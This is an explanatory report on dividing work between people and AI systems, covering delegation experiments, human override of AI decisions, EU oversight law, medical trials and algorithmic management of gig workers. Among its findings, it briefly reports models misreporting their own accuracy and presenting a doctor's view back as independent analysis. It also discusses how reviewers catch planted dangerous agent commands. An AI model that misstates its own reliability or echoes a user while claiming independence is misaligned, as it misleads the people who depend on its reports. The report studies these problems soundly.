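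Participants may have wanted to avoid a tedious job more than they wanted to take orders from a robot. They had to write their allocations on blank paper, with no practice, while keeping track of how long each worker took on 16 separate steps. With better planning software, they might have been more willing to allocate the tasks themselves.

They also gave themselves about 11 to 12% more work than the robot gave them. Gombolay and colleagues connect this with the planning fallacy, in which people underestimate how long they will need and overestimate how long others will. The people who kept photographs they could not identify made a similar mistake.

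A second group did the same job with a human in the robot's place. This person pretended to plan with pen and paper while the same software produced the schedule. Participants rated the human colleague as more understanding and trustworthy than the robot, but their answers depended much less on who had allocated the work. Taking over the planning raised people's opinion of the robot more than their opinion of the human.

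The participants were students and young professionals who worked for one 90-minute session, and their jobs did not depend on it. Employees who take assignments from software every day might feel differently, and Gombolay and colleagues call for longer studies with manufacturing workers.

### Do the findings hold for language models?

The classifier in the photograph study had an average score of 76.9%, close to its actual accuracy of 77 out of 100 photographs. AI agents built on language models can plan, write and hold a conversation, but it is less clear that they can identify the cases they are likely to get wrong. Experiments on who should assign tasks are also scarce. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of more than 100 experiments on people working with AI, only a small subset of which involved handing over decisions in a structured way.

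Ju and Aral's *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2026) reports one of the largest recent experiments on how much people hand over. The experiment randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an AI agent, without telling them which. Participants had 40 minutes to produce as many advertisements for a think tank as they could. The agent could chat, edit text, and choose or generate images, but only a person could submit an advertisement.

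People working with the agent each produced 50% more advertisements. Independent raters judged the text of these advertisements better and the images slightly worse, and the advertisements were more alike. In a test of about 2,000 advertisements on the social network X, those made with and without the agent performed about equally well overall.

People also delegated 17% more work to the agent than to a human partner and made 62% fewer text edits themselves. Those who correctly guessed that their partner was an AI were more likely to delegate. More delegation was associated with better text but not better images. This fits the deferral rule, since handing over work helps only when the other party is good at it.

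Ju and Aral did not assign people to delegate more or less, so the link between delegation and quality could have other causes. They also measured delegation by the share of the text that the partner wrote. The software prompted the agent every ten seconds to consider acting, so the agent could fill in a headline without being asked, and some of the extra "delegation" may have been unrequested work of this kind. The experiment used GPT-4o in October 2024, which newer models have since surpassed, and it had no group of people working alone.

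Li and colleagues tested newer models in the role of assigning the work. A model and a person each controlled a figure in a small maze, and the team won when either figure reached the target. On each turn the model could move its own figure, tell the person which way to move, or let the person choose. The researchers varied which figure had the shorter route.

Three of the four models, including OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, could solve almost every maze alone. They nearly always moved their own figure first when the routes were equal or theirs was shorter. When the person's route was shorter, they gave the person the first move in about 80% of games. The fourth, Command R, solved only 22% of mazes alone and involved the person at about the same rate whichever route was shorter. Counting how often a model involves a person would therefore be a poor way to measure how well it divides the work.

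Whenever a model gave the person the first move, it also told them where to go. The models delegated the action but kept the authority to direct it, though the person could ignore the instruction. That was reasonable in this game because the model could see the whole maze and the person only a small part. All four human players were co-authors of the study, so Li and colleagues present the results as a description of these games, not an estimate for people in general.

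These models could work out from the map who was nearer to the target, which is a different problem from judging whether they know an answer. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) describes a game in which large language models could answer a question or pass it to a teammate. Claude Opus 4.1 kept fairly good track of the teammate's accuracy but sometimes invented a figure for its own, and some of its choices contradicted its stated reasoning. Grok 3 tended to delegate too readily. Both are 2025 models, so newer ones may do better.

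Passing work between AI agents causes similar problems. In *Lost in Delegation* (2026), single agents that used their own tools were generally at least as accurate at answering questions as systems in which one agent delegated to others. On questions newer than the models' training data, the delegating systems' accuracy was about ten percentage points lower than on older questions, while the single agents' accuracy held steady. When delegation was optional, the coordinating agent answered 21% of the questions from memory, which is risky because models without tools got at most 6% of the newer questions right.

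So the result for the photograph classifier may not hold for a language model. Before giving a model authority to decide which cases people see, an employer should check that the model's confidence predicts its errors on that kind of work. People's poor self-knowledge may also matter more as agents take on longer jobs. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) points out that longer jobs give people fewer chances to step in, so more depends on what they hand over and how they describe it at the start.

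### Checking, responsibility and practice

Delegating well takes more than choosing a good worker. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, sets out a framework for the rest. It defines delegation as handing over a task together with authority, responsibility and a clear account of what is wanted. Either a person or an AI can delegate the task or receive it, and the researchers note that companies already use software to assign work to drivers and warehouse staff.

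The delegator first splits the job into parts. Under a rule called contract-first decomposition, it may hand over a part only if someone can check the result. If a part is too vague or expensive to check, the delegator splits it again. It then looks for a suitable person or agent, comparing price, speed and reliability, and agrees with the worker on limits, progress reports and how much freedom the worker has. During the work, it watches for problems and can give the task to someone else. At the end, it checks the result before paying. The delegator skips these steps for very small jobs, because the arrangements would be more work than the job itself.

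Suppose an agent at the bank has to clear a backlog of applications. It could have another agent check payslips against tax records, because a clerk can verify a sample of the results. A decision about whether an applicant is trustworthy can't be verified in the same way. The first agent could split that decision into checks on income, debts and past payments, but some judgement about the whole applicant would probably remain. The rule works better for code and calculations, which have definite tests, than for decisions like this one.

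The framework also covers chains in which one agent hands work to a second, which hands it to a third. Each party stays responsible for whatever it passed on and must check the result before using it. At certain points, which Tomašev and colleagues call liability firebreaks, an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the person at the top for fresh authority. These firebreaks would keep a vague instruction from passing through several agents before anybody questioned it.

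Tomašev and colleagues share Bainbridge's concern that people will lose their skills if machines take all the routine work. They propose that the system give people some tasks it would otherwise have given to an AI. The system could also track what junior staff can do and send them work slightly beyond it, with less help as they improve.

Giving the person cases for practice deliberately breaks the deferral rule and lowers accuracy in the short term. In the example of 100 cases, suppose the AI passes on its 20 unsure cases and ten of its sure ones. The person gets 75% of those ten right, where the AI would get 90%, so the total falls from 87 correct answers to 85.5. But if lack of practice lowered the person's accuracy on the unsure cases from 75% to 55%, the total would fall back to 83, erasing the whole gain from deferring. Practice would be worthwhile if it prevented that loss, but nobody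 knows how many cases it would take. Johnson found only two studies of adaptive automation that tested people's manual performance afterwards, and their results were mixed.

The framework is a design, presented without an experiment to test it. Its list of requirements is still useful to anyone writing rules for an agent, because it includes questions the deferral rule leaves out, such as who checks the result.

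### A car that asks for advice

Driverless taxis already call on people in a way that resembles deferral. If a car cannot interpret a scene, such as a lane half closed by traffic cones, it can send a question to a remote worker, who looks at the images from its cameras. According to a 2024 blog post by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, the worker can answer a question, mark a lane as closed or propose a path. The car evaluates the response along with its own sensor data and stays in control of the driving throughout.

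This reverses the roles of the bank's advisory program and its clerk, because the machine decides when to ask the worker for advice and whether to follow it. A short delay in the connection also matters less than it would if the worker were steering.

Waymo's description is fair about who drives, but less informative about who determines the outcome. The company acknowledged that one of its cars ran a red light in San Francisco in January 2024 after a remote worker gave it a wrong instruction. The car kept its formal authority over the driving, like a clerk who approves a bad recommendation.

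The arrangement also depends on someone being free to answer. In December 2025 a power cut switched off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm. Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Each request may have been sensible by itself, but the deferral rule applies to one case at a time and ignores the queue. Waymo said it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. The company decides how readily a car should ask, rather than leaving that to the cars or the remote workers.

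## Does giving a person the final say improve decisions?

Waymo's remote workers advise the car, but the car decides. For decisions about people, European lawmakers have preferred that a machine advise and a person decide, or at least be able to change the result. They treat the person's final say as a protection. Researchers can test whether it also improves decisions by comparing the results a person has reviewed with what the machine would have decided alone.

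### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's general data protection law, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, the law authorises it with safeguards, or the person has explicitly agreed to it. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

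The word "solely" seems to let a bank avoid the rule by having a clerk sign whatever the program recommends. The EU's highest court made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told the woman her score and roughly how it was calculated, but kept the details secret and argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

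The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. The judges also found that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally couldn't, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

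The judges thus considered who had control as well as who had formal authority. But they did not say how often a clerk must depart from the score for the bank to no longer be drawing "strongly" on it.

The European Commission proposed changes to the data protection law in November 2025, including a rewrite of Article 22. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital-rights network EDRi, noted that member states appeared to have dropped the rewrite from their own draft. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed a negotiating position in October 2026 but could not start talks until the European Parliament had settled its own. The 2016 wording still applies for now.

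The EU's AI Act has more detailed requirements for systems it classes as high-risk (the current text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page). Suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them "effectively". Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the system's output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule has some exceptions for policing and border control.

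The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, delayed Article 14 until 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring and hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Lawmakers attributed the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank that installs its loan program in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design may never have to meet Article 14.

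Article 14 does not specify how many of the machine's mistakes an effective overseer must catch or how many of its good decisions the overseer may wrongly override, though both numbers matter.

### When a reviewer helps

Suppose a machine makes a decision and a reviewer can change it before it takes effect. Three probabilities determine how often the final decision is right:

- **a** is the probability that the machine is right.
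- **h** is the probability that the reviewer spoils a right answer (the harm).
- **c** is the probability that the reviewer repairs a wrong one (the correction).

The final decision is right if the machine was right and the reviewer left the answer alone, or if the machine was wrong and the reviewer repaired it:

joint accuracy = a(1 − h) + (1 − a)c

Without a reviewer, accuracy is simply a. Review therefore helps only if:

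a(1 − h) + (1 − a)c > a

Subtracting a from both sides and moving the harm to the right gives (1 − a)c > ah, which means that the reviewer must repair more answers than they spoil. Dividing both sides by h(1 − a) gives:

c/h > a/(1 − a)

The right-hand side is the odds that the machine is correct, and it rises steeply as the machine improves.

| Machine's accuracy | Mistakes per 1,000 decisions | c/h must exceed | If the reviewer repairs half the mistakes, h must stay below |
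|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 4 | 12.5% |
| 95% | 50 | 19 | 2.6% |
| 99% | 10 | 99 | 0.5% |

Suppose a clerk repairs 60% of the program's mistakes and spoils 4% of its right answers, a ratio of 15, however accurate the program is. If the program is 80% accurate, the clerk raises the number of right decisions per 1,000 from 800 to 888. If it is 95% accurate, the clerk repairs 30 decisions but spoils 38, so the total falls from 950 to 942. At 99%, the clerk repairs six and spoils about 40, and the total falls from 990 to about 956. If the bank replaces the 95% program with the 99% one, the program gives 40 more right answers per 1,000, but the total after the clerk's review rises by only about 14.

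A real clerk's c and h would probably change with the program. People who rarely see a mistake tend to stop looking for one, which lowers c, but they may also override less often, which lowers h. If a clerk approves everything, c and h are both zero, and the employer pays a salary with no change in accuracy.

For yes-or-no decisions, review raises accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right, because every override either corrects a mistake or creates one. A bank could test this condition on a sample of its clerks' overrides, without estimating c or h. If there are more than two possible answers, a reviewer can also replace one wrong answer with another, which leaves accuracy unchanged.

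### What accuracy leaves out

The formula counts all errors equally, but some are much worse than others. If M is the cost of letting a machine's mistake through and S is the cost of spoiling a right answer, the condition becomes:

c/h > a/(1 − a) × S/M

A reviewer who misses most mistakes can still be worth having when mistakes are rare and disastrous. Testers of Anthropic's coding agent stopped 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. Suppose that 99% of an agent's commands are safe. If both kinds of error were equally bad, these testers would do more good than harm only if they wrongly refused fewer than about one safe command in 730. But refusing a safe command may waste a minute, while approving a dangerous one may destroy a week's work. If the second error is 100 times as bad, the testers could refuse about one safe command in seven and still do more good than harm.

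Appeals also change the calculation, because people who contest a decision are not a random sample. If a program is right about 95% of all applicants but only 70% of those who appeal, the required ratio falls from 19 to 2.3. People who appeal can also supply a missing payslip or explain an odd payment. Article 22's right to contest a decision could therefore improve accuracy more than having a clerk skim every file, though it doesn't help people who don't realise that the program made a mistake in their case.

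Reviewers may also have information that the machine lacks. A clerk who phones an applicant might learn that the applicant's employer is about to close. This is one of the best arguments for giving a person the final say. But the clerk also learns from the call whether the applicant is charming, and may not be able to tell which of the two should affect the decision.

### Overrides in hiring and bail

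*Discretion in Hiring* (Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li, 2018) tested whether people's overrides reflect useful private knowledge. It studied 15 firms that introduced a computer-scored test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whom they liked.

After the hiring test was introduced, new hires stayed in their jobs about 15% longer. But managers could make exceptions, such as hiring a lower-rated yellow applicant while a higher-rated green one was available, and those who made more exceptions had hires who left sooner. If these managers had been acting on something the test missed, their hires should have stayed at least as long as other managers' hires.

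A manager might choose a more productive worker despite expecting a shorter stay, but the study found no sign of this in the jobs for which it had output data. The firms also did not assign managers at random, so managers who made many exceptions may have differed in other ways. The study is still good evidence that these managers overrode the test too often, though it does not show that every exception was a mistake.

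In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) studied individual American judges who decided whether to release defendants before trial and could override an algorithm's recommendation. These overrides are hard to evaluate because nobody learns whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have missed a court date or committed a crime if released. The researchers relied on cases being assigned to judges more or less at random, so differences between judges' results reflected the judges rather than their defendants.

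About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than it did. The better judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to react less to dramatic events.

Giving every judge the final say would have lowered a court's overall accuracy, but giving it only to the best judges would have raised it. Such a selective policy would be hard to arrange, since the court would need to know who its best judges were and the others would probably object. Accuracy here means predicting misconduct before trial, and judges may reasonably care about other things, such as who would look after a defendant's children.

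### A hundred experiments on combining people and AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured how well people and AI each did alone and how well they did together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Researchers who compare assisted people only with unassisted people can therefore report a success even when the AI would have done better alone.

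The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better, but did worse than the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI's answer.

They illustrate this with two tasks from one set of experiments, in which the AI was right 73% of the time.

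| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI was equally accurate in both tasks, so both required the same ratio, about 2.7. People easily met it in the bird task but not in the hotel review task. Explanations and confidence scores, which many designers add to help people judge the AI's advice, made no significant difference across the pooled experiments.

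All these experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so few involved anything like the AI systems of late 2026. The average result is less useful than the pattern that a human final say lowered performance on tasks where AI outperformed people. As AI improves, it overtakes people at more tasks. In a medical example reported by the trade magazine Medical Economics, OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 difficult cases, compared with 15.9% for a group of 20 physicians on a subset of those cases.

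The average was also better for creative tasks, such as writing, than for choosing among fixed options, where it was clearly negative. A person editing a draft can keep the good parts, which isn't possible when overriding a yes-or-no decision.

### Doctors who decide last

Most of the recent trials have been in medicine. In a 2024 trial, doctors who could consult GPT-4 did not diagnose written cases significantly better than doctors who used only conventional resources such as reference works and search engines. The doctors without AI had a median score of 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Several of the researchers wondered whether the doctors had not known how to use the model, so they designed a more structured way of working with it.

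In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues set up a version of GPT-4 that analysed each case, compared its analysis with the clinician's, and criticised both. They randomly assigned 70 clinicians to see the AI's analysis before or after giving their own. Clinicians in both groups wrote the final answers.

| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
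| Clinicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| AI's opinion after the clinician's | 82% |
| AI's opinion before the clinician's | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both ways of using the AI beat conventional resources. The three-point difference between the two could easily be chance, since the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. The group that saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9% higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that a doctor would act on. This result is a reason to test the order again, but the researchers call their findings a source of hypotheses.

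The order also affected the AI's answers. When the AI gave its opinion after receiving the clinician's, its list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when it went first. A clinician who asks for a second opinion may therefore get their own opinion back in different words. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) raises the same concern, that a model can adopt a doctor's view and present it as independent analysis. A hospital could avoid this by having the AI write its opinion before it receives the doctor's, and showing the doctor that opinion only after they have answered.

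Everett and colleagues varied who gave an opinion first, but clinicians always made the final decision. The effect of that final say can only be judged by comparing the clinicians' scores with the AI's score alone, and that difference was also too small to be conclusive. Other trials have the same limit. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026), for example, describes a trial planned to detect a 16% difference between doctors with and without AI. Trials of this size can show that AI helps doctors, but they are too small to show whether doctors raise or lower an AI's accuracy by two points.

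According to the summary of medical evidence in *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors with language models usually diagnose better than doctors without them, though the size of the gain varies a lot and many studies are at risk of bias. In a trial on managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than doctors without it but took longer, and they did not necessarily outperform GPT-4 alone.

### Counting the overrides

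In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology doctors 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources, and then gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one of the 46 did worse with the AI than alone.

The AI's advice seems to have helped the doctors, but their final answers were still less accurate than the advice itself. The published counts imply that the AI was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%.

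| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's final answer was right | 577 | 31 |
| Doctor's final answer was wrong | 67 | 61 |

The doctors ended up with the wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases where the AI was right (h = 0.10), and with the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where it was wrong (c = 0.34). The ratio c/h was about 3.2, but with an AI this accurate it had to exceed 7 for the doctors' final say to improve accuracy.

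Most of the loss came from doctors rejecting good advice. In 61 decisions, a doctor who started with a wrong answer saw the AI's right one and did not adopt it. In 17, a doctor gave up a right answer after seeing the AI's wrong one. If the doctors had never given up a right answer after bad advice, their accuracy would have been 84.9%, still below the AI's. If they had instead accepted all the good advice, it would have been 90.9%, higher than either the doctors or the AI achieved alone.

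These were exam questions, with no patient to examine and no family to talk to, so the doctors had little chance to use private information. They may also have been reluctant to change an answer they had already committed to. On the other hand, the AI in this study ran on Llama 4 Scout, which is far from the strongest model. The same software running on GPT-5 got 93% of a larger set of questions right, and at that accuracy the ratio would need to exceed 13.

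### Trusting too much and too little

Some of the dermatology doctors gave up a right answer for the machine's wrong one, which is a form of automation bias. The bias can also cause omissions, as when a doctor overlooks a growth because the software did not mark it. Rejecting a machine's advice without good reason is usually called algorithm aversion, a term from a 2015 paper by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey. They found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to rely on it, even if they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster.

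Automation bias lowers c in the review condition, and algorithm aversion raises h. The same person can show both, accepting the machine's advice when it is worded confidently and rejecting it when it is unfamiliar.

This makes simple remedies unreliable. Suppose a bank warns its clerks that the program makes mistakes, and they respond by overriding it twice as often, whether it is right or wrong. If they used to correct 30% of its mistakes and overturn 2% of its right answers, they now correct 60% and overturn 4%. The ratio between the two rates is still 15. With a program that is 95% accurate, the clerks' overrides used to result in four fewer right decisions per thousand, and after the warning they result in eight fewer. To improve decisions, the warning would have to help clerks tell right answers from wrong ones.

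Showing the AI's evidence has a similar problem. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) reports that interviews and other research with physicians have linked their distrust of AI partly to the lack of a visible trail of evidence. Adding sources should therefore reduce unwarranted rejection, and it seemed to in Chanda and colleagues' study. Doctors who started with a wrong answer adopted the AI's right one 77% of the time if they thought at least one source supported it, and 34% of the time if they did not.

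But apparent support also made bad advice more persuasive. Doctors who started with the right answer resisted wrong advice in 23 of 25 cases when no source seemed to support it, and in only 8 of 23 when one did. They had good reason to take sources seriously, since the AI was right more often when its sources supported its answer, but a wrong answer with a plausible source looks just like a right one. The numbers are small, and the doctors judged the sources for themselves, so other differences between the questions may explain part of the effect.

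Explanations have not solved the problem either. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, even when it came with visual explanations.

Article 14 requires suppliers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, but does not mention algorithm aversion. The paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for focusing on suppliers and neglecting how the system's design and the setting where people use it cause the bias. Even careful warnings from a supplier can fail if a hospital gives each doctor only 90 seconds per scan.

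### Can oversight make a bad system look safe?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and argued that most people cannot do what the policies ask of them. They struggle to judge the quality of an algorithm's advice, and their overrides often make decisions worse.

Green's more troubling claim is that such policies can do harm by making faulty systems acceptable. Suppose a welfare office wants to buy a program that wrongly flags many honest claimants for fraud. A rule requiring human oversight would leave those errors in place but make the program easier to buy. The office could answer critics by pointing to the official who has the final say, even if that official almost never overrules the program, instead of having to defend the program itself.

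He would require a government agency to show, before using an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the task and that the proposed form of oversight works. The agency would then have to submit that evidence for public review.

The usual reply is that poor oversight is a reason to design it better. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, argue that human control is meaningful only if people can understand the system, intervene, and affect the outcome through their choices. Some evidence supports this reply. A tenth of the bail judges beat the algorithm, and people combined well with AI in the bird task. A designer could send reviewers only the cases that people appeal or where the machine's prediction is uncertain, and could choose reviewers by their record. Reviewers would also need regular practice without the machine to keep their skills.

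Liu and Xu also recommend that people always make the final decision in high-risk work, such as robotic surgery. This is harder to justify on grounds of accuracy, because high stakes do not make the reviewer better at spotting mistakes. The case for a human veto is stronger when one kind of error is far worse than the other and the person can prevent it by saying no.

Green also wants evidence that oversight works, so his criticism and this reply partly agree. He is correct that an untested right to override should not count as a safeguard. But his general pessimism about people's abilities fits some tasks better than others, and finding out which requires measuring c and h for each task.

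A hospital can test whether giving radiologists the final say improves decisions by mixing scans with known diagnoses into their normal work and showing the AI's correct advice on some and wrong advice on others. A bank would find this harder because it never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid. It could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, accepting some losses to find out. Courts could hardly release defendants at random for the same purpose, so the bail researchers had to compare judges instead.

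Article 14 allows for such tests. It requires suppliers to make "effective" oversight possible, and lawmakers delayed the rule partly to wait for technical standards. Those standards could require each supplier to report how many planted mistakes trained reviewers caught and how many correct results they changed.

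## How does software direct people at work?

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate or discipline workers. In many jobs, the software's output is an instruction that the worker has little power to change, unlike a proposal sent to a reviewer with the final say. Software may direct a warehouse worker to the next shelf, time the walk and score the whole shift. The bank's third arrangement, in which the program tells the clerk which applicants to telephone, is a mild case of algorithmic management.

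Katherine Kellogg, Melissa Valentine and Angèle Christin's *Algorithms at Work* (2020), a review of research from several disciplines, gives a widely used account of how software directs workers. It starts from the older idea that employers control factory and office workers by directing, evaluating and disciplining them, and identifies two ways software does each.

| What the employer does | How software does it |
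|---|---|
| Directs | **Restricting:** it shows workers only some information, or allows only some actions |
| | **Recommending:** it suggests the choice the employer prefers |
| Evaluates | **Recording:** it collects detailed data on what workers do, often as they do it |
| | **Rating:** it turns those data, and customers' opinions, into scores and rankings |
| Disciplines | **Replacing:** it removes workers who fall short and gives their work to others |
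| | **Rewarding:** it gives those who do well more work, money or status |

### One rider's shift

Suppose a rider opens a food-delivery app at six on a Friday evening. The app and its figures are invented, but its features are common.

A delivery app offers a rider €5.20 to collect a meal 900 metres away and take it another three kilometres. The rider has 30 seconds to accept. The software has already determined who sees the job, what it pays and how much to reveal about it. Some apps restrict information by showing the customer's address only after the rider accepts. The rider can refuse, and not responding counts as refusal, so the rider is assigned the job only by consenting to it.

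A rider who may refuse any single job can still lose benefits by refusing too many. Suppose the app gives first choice of shifts to riders who accept at least 90% of offers. A rider who has turned down 3 of 20 offers has an acceptance rate of 85%. To reach 90%, the rider must accept the next ten in a row (27 of 30), including any that pay badly or involve a dangerous road. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that Human Rights Watch found the same pressure among platform drivers in a dozen countries, who said they had accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk.

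Once the rider accepts, the app draws a route. The route is usually only a recommendation, and a rider who knows the city may find a quicker way. The app records the rider's position whichever way they go.

The software also sets the delivery time promised to the customer, and the rider can't renegotiate it. If it allows 24 minutes for the job and the restaurant hands over the meal eight minutes late, the delay uses up a third of that time, and the rider has to speed or be late. An app that counts the delay against the rider breaks the rule that responsibility should not exceed authority, because the rider has no authority over the kitchen.

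After a delivery, the customer gives the rider a star rating. The software combines ratings with lateness, refusals and missed shifts. Riders cannot opt out, and they often cannot see how much each item counts. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system had unlawfully reduced riders' access to shifts when they missed work, even if they had been sick or on strike. The system treated every absence alike, so it penalized strikers without needing a rule aimed at them.

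Software also directs workers through pay. The app sets the price of each job and may add a bonus, say €25 for finishing 15 deliveries by midnight. A rider who has done 13 by half past eleven has a strong reason to take whatever comes next. Riders can refuse a price but can't bargain over it, and low earnings make refusing harder. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a survey of about 1,000 platform workers in Paris and Bordeaux, who earned less than €4 an hour after expenses.

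Just before midnight, the app locks the rider's account for suspected fraud, perhaps because the phone's reported position jumped across a river. The rider can't refuse the suspension and may have only a web form to contest it. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those said they were later cleared of wrongdoing. Human Rights Watch is a campaign group and relied on workers' own reports, so these figures are a poor guide to how often suspensions are mistaken in general. Workers who are cleared have still lost the income from the days they were suspended.

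Throughout the shift, the rider has control authority over the bicycle and the company has change authority over the app. The company's managers could raise the acceptance threshold from 90% to 95% overnight, and the rider might not find out until the good shifts were no longer available.

Before software, foremen with stopwatches timed and disciplined workers. Kellogg, Valentine and Christin argue that software does this more comprehensively, responds at once, and is harder for workers to understand. They also describe how workers resist, for example by ignoring recommendations, comparing notes online about how ratings work, or asking customers directly for good reviews.

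### How far it has spread

Surveys also find algorithmic management in ordinary firms, but their headline figures range from about a quarter to 90%. Much of this variation comes from differences in who was surveyed and what they were asked.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed over 6,000 middle managers in the United States, Japan, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Its *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* defines algorithmic management as software that automates or supports managerial tasks. In October 2026 the European Commission published a Flash Eurobarometer poll of small and medium-sized firms and mid-caps, which are somewhat larger. EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) gives the poll's definitions and main results.

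Other evidence comes from surveys of workers. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe*, by Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues (2025), uses a survey of more than 70,000 workers across the EU by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. *Computer in command* (2024), from FEPS, a foundation linked to Europe's centre-left parties, covers more than 6,000 union members in four Nordic countries.

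| Survey | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, managers | The firm provides at least one of 15 tools | 90% in the United States, 76% to 81% in the four European countries, lower in Japan |
| Flash Eurobarometer, firms | The firm uses AI or algorithmic management | 42% |
| Joint Research Centre, workers | Software allocates or evaluates the person's work | About 25% |
| FEPS, union members | The person experiences at least one form, in sectors such as warehousing and telemarketing | 76% |

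The OECD's threshold is low enough that a firm qualifies if its software drafts the weekly rota, even if a manager rewrites it. Countries differ more in the number of tools their firms provide. The OECD reports that 76% of American managers said their firms provided ten or more of the 15 tools, while European firms most often provided three to five and Japanese firms one. Tools for evaluating workers were very common only in the United States.

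The Eurobarometer's 42% covers AI and algorithmic management together, so a firm with a customer-service chatbot counts even if no software manages its staff. Some 36% use these tools to monitor performance and productivity, and 30% use them for logistics, planning and staff scheduling. These appear to be shares of the firms that use the tools, as The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) describes them. They could hardly be shares of all firms, because 47% reported using the tools for customer service, more than the 42% that use them at all. On that reading, only about 15% of the firms surveyed (36% of 42%) monitor performance this way, and about 13% use the tools for logistics, planning and scheduling.

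The Joint Research Centre's figure of a quarter of EU workers, reported in Digital Watch's *Most EU workers now rely on digital tools and AI*, is the best of these figures for how many people have their work directed or judged by software. It comes from a representative sample and counts workers' own experience rather than what their employers have installed.

Workers' answers also depend on the wording. Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, asked about the same subject in its 2024 survey. The percentages in its report *Prevalence of algorithmic management in the EU by sector* (2026) include everyone who said a computer program did the task "to either a large extent or some extent". A nurse whose rota a program occasionally adjusts could therefore be counted with the delivery rider.

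The choice of sample can matter even more. CEC European Managers' *Supervisors or System Stewards?* (2026) cites a survey by Eurofound and the European Labour Authority in which 75% of participating workers reported constant time tracking. In the Joint Research Centre's survey, 37% said their employer monitored their working hours. The lower figure is a safer estimate for the EU as a whole.

### What it does to workers

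In research on health at work, "job strain" usually means high demands combined with little say over how to meet them. Algorithmic management could raise the demands and reduce workers' say. If a delivery app sets the pace, for example, riders may lose the small freedoms that make a fast pace bearable, such as resting for five minutes after a hill.

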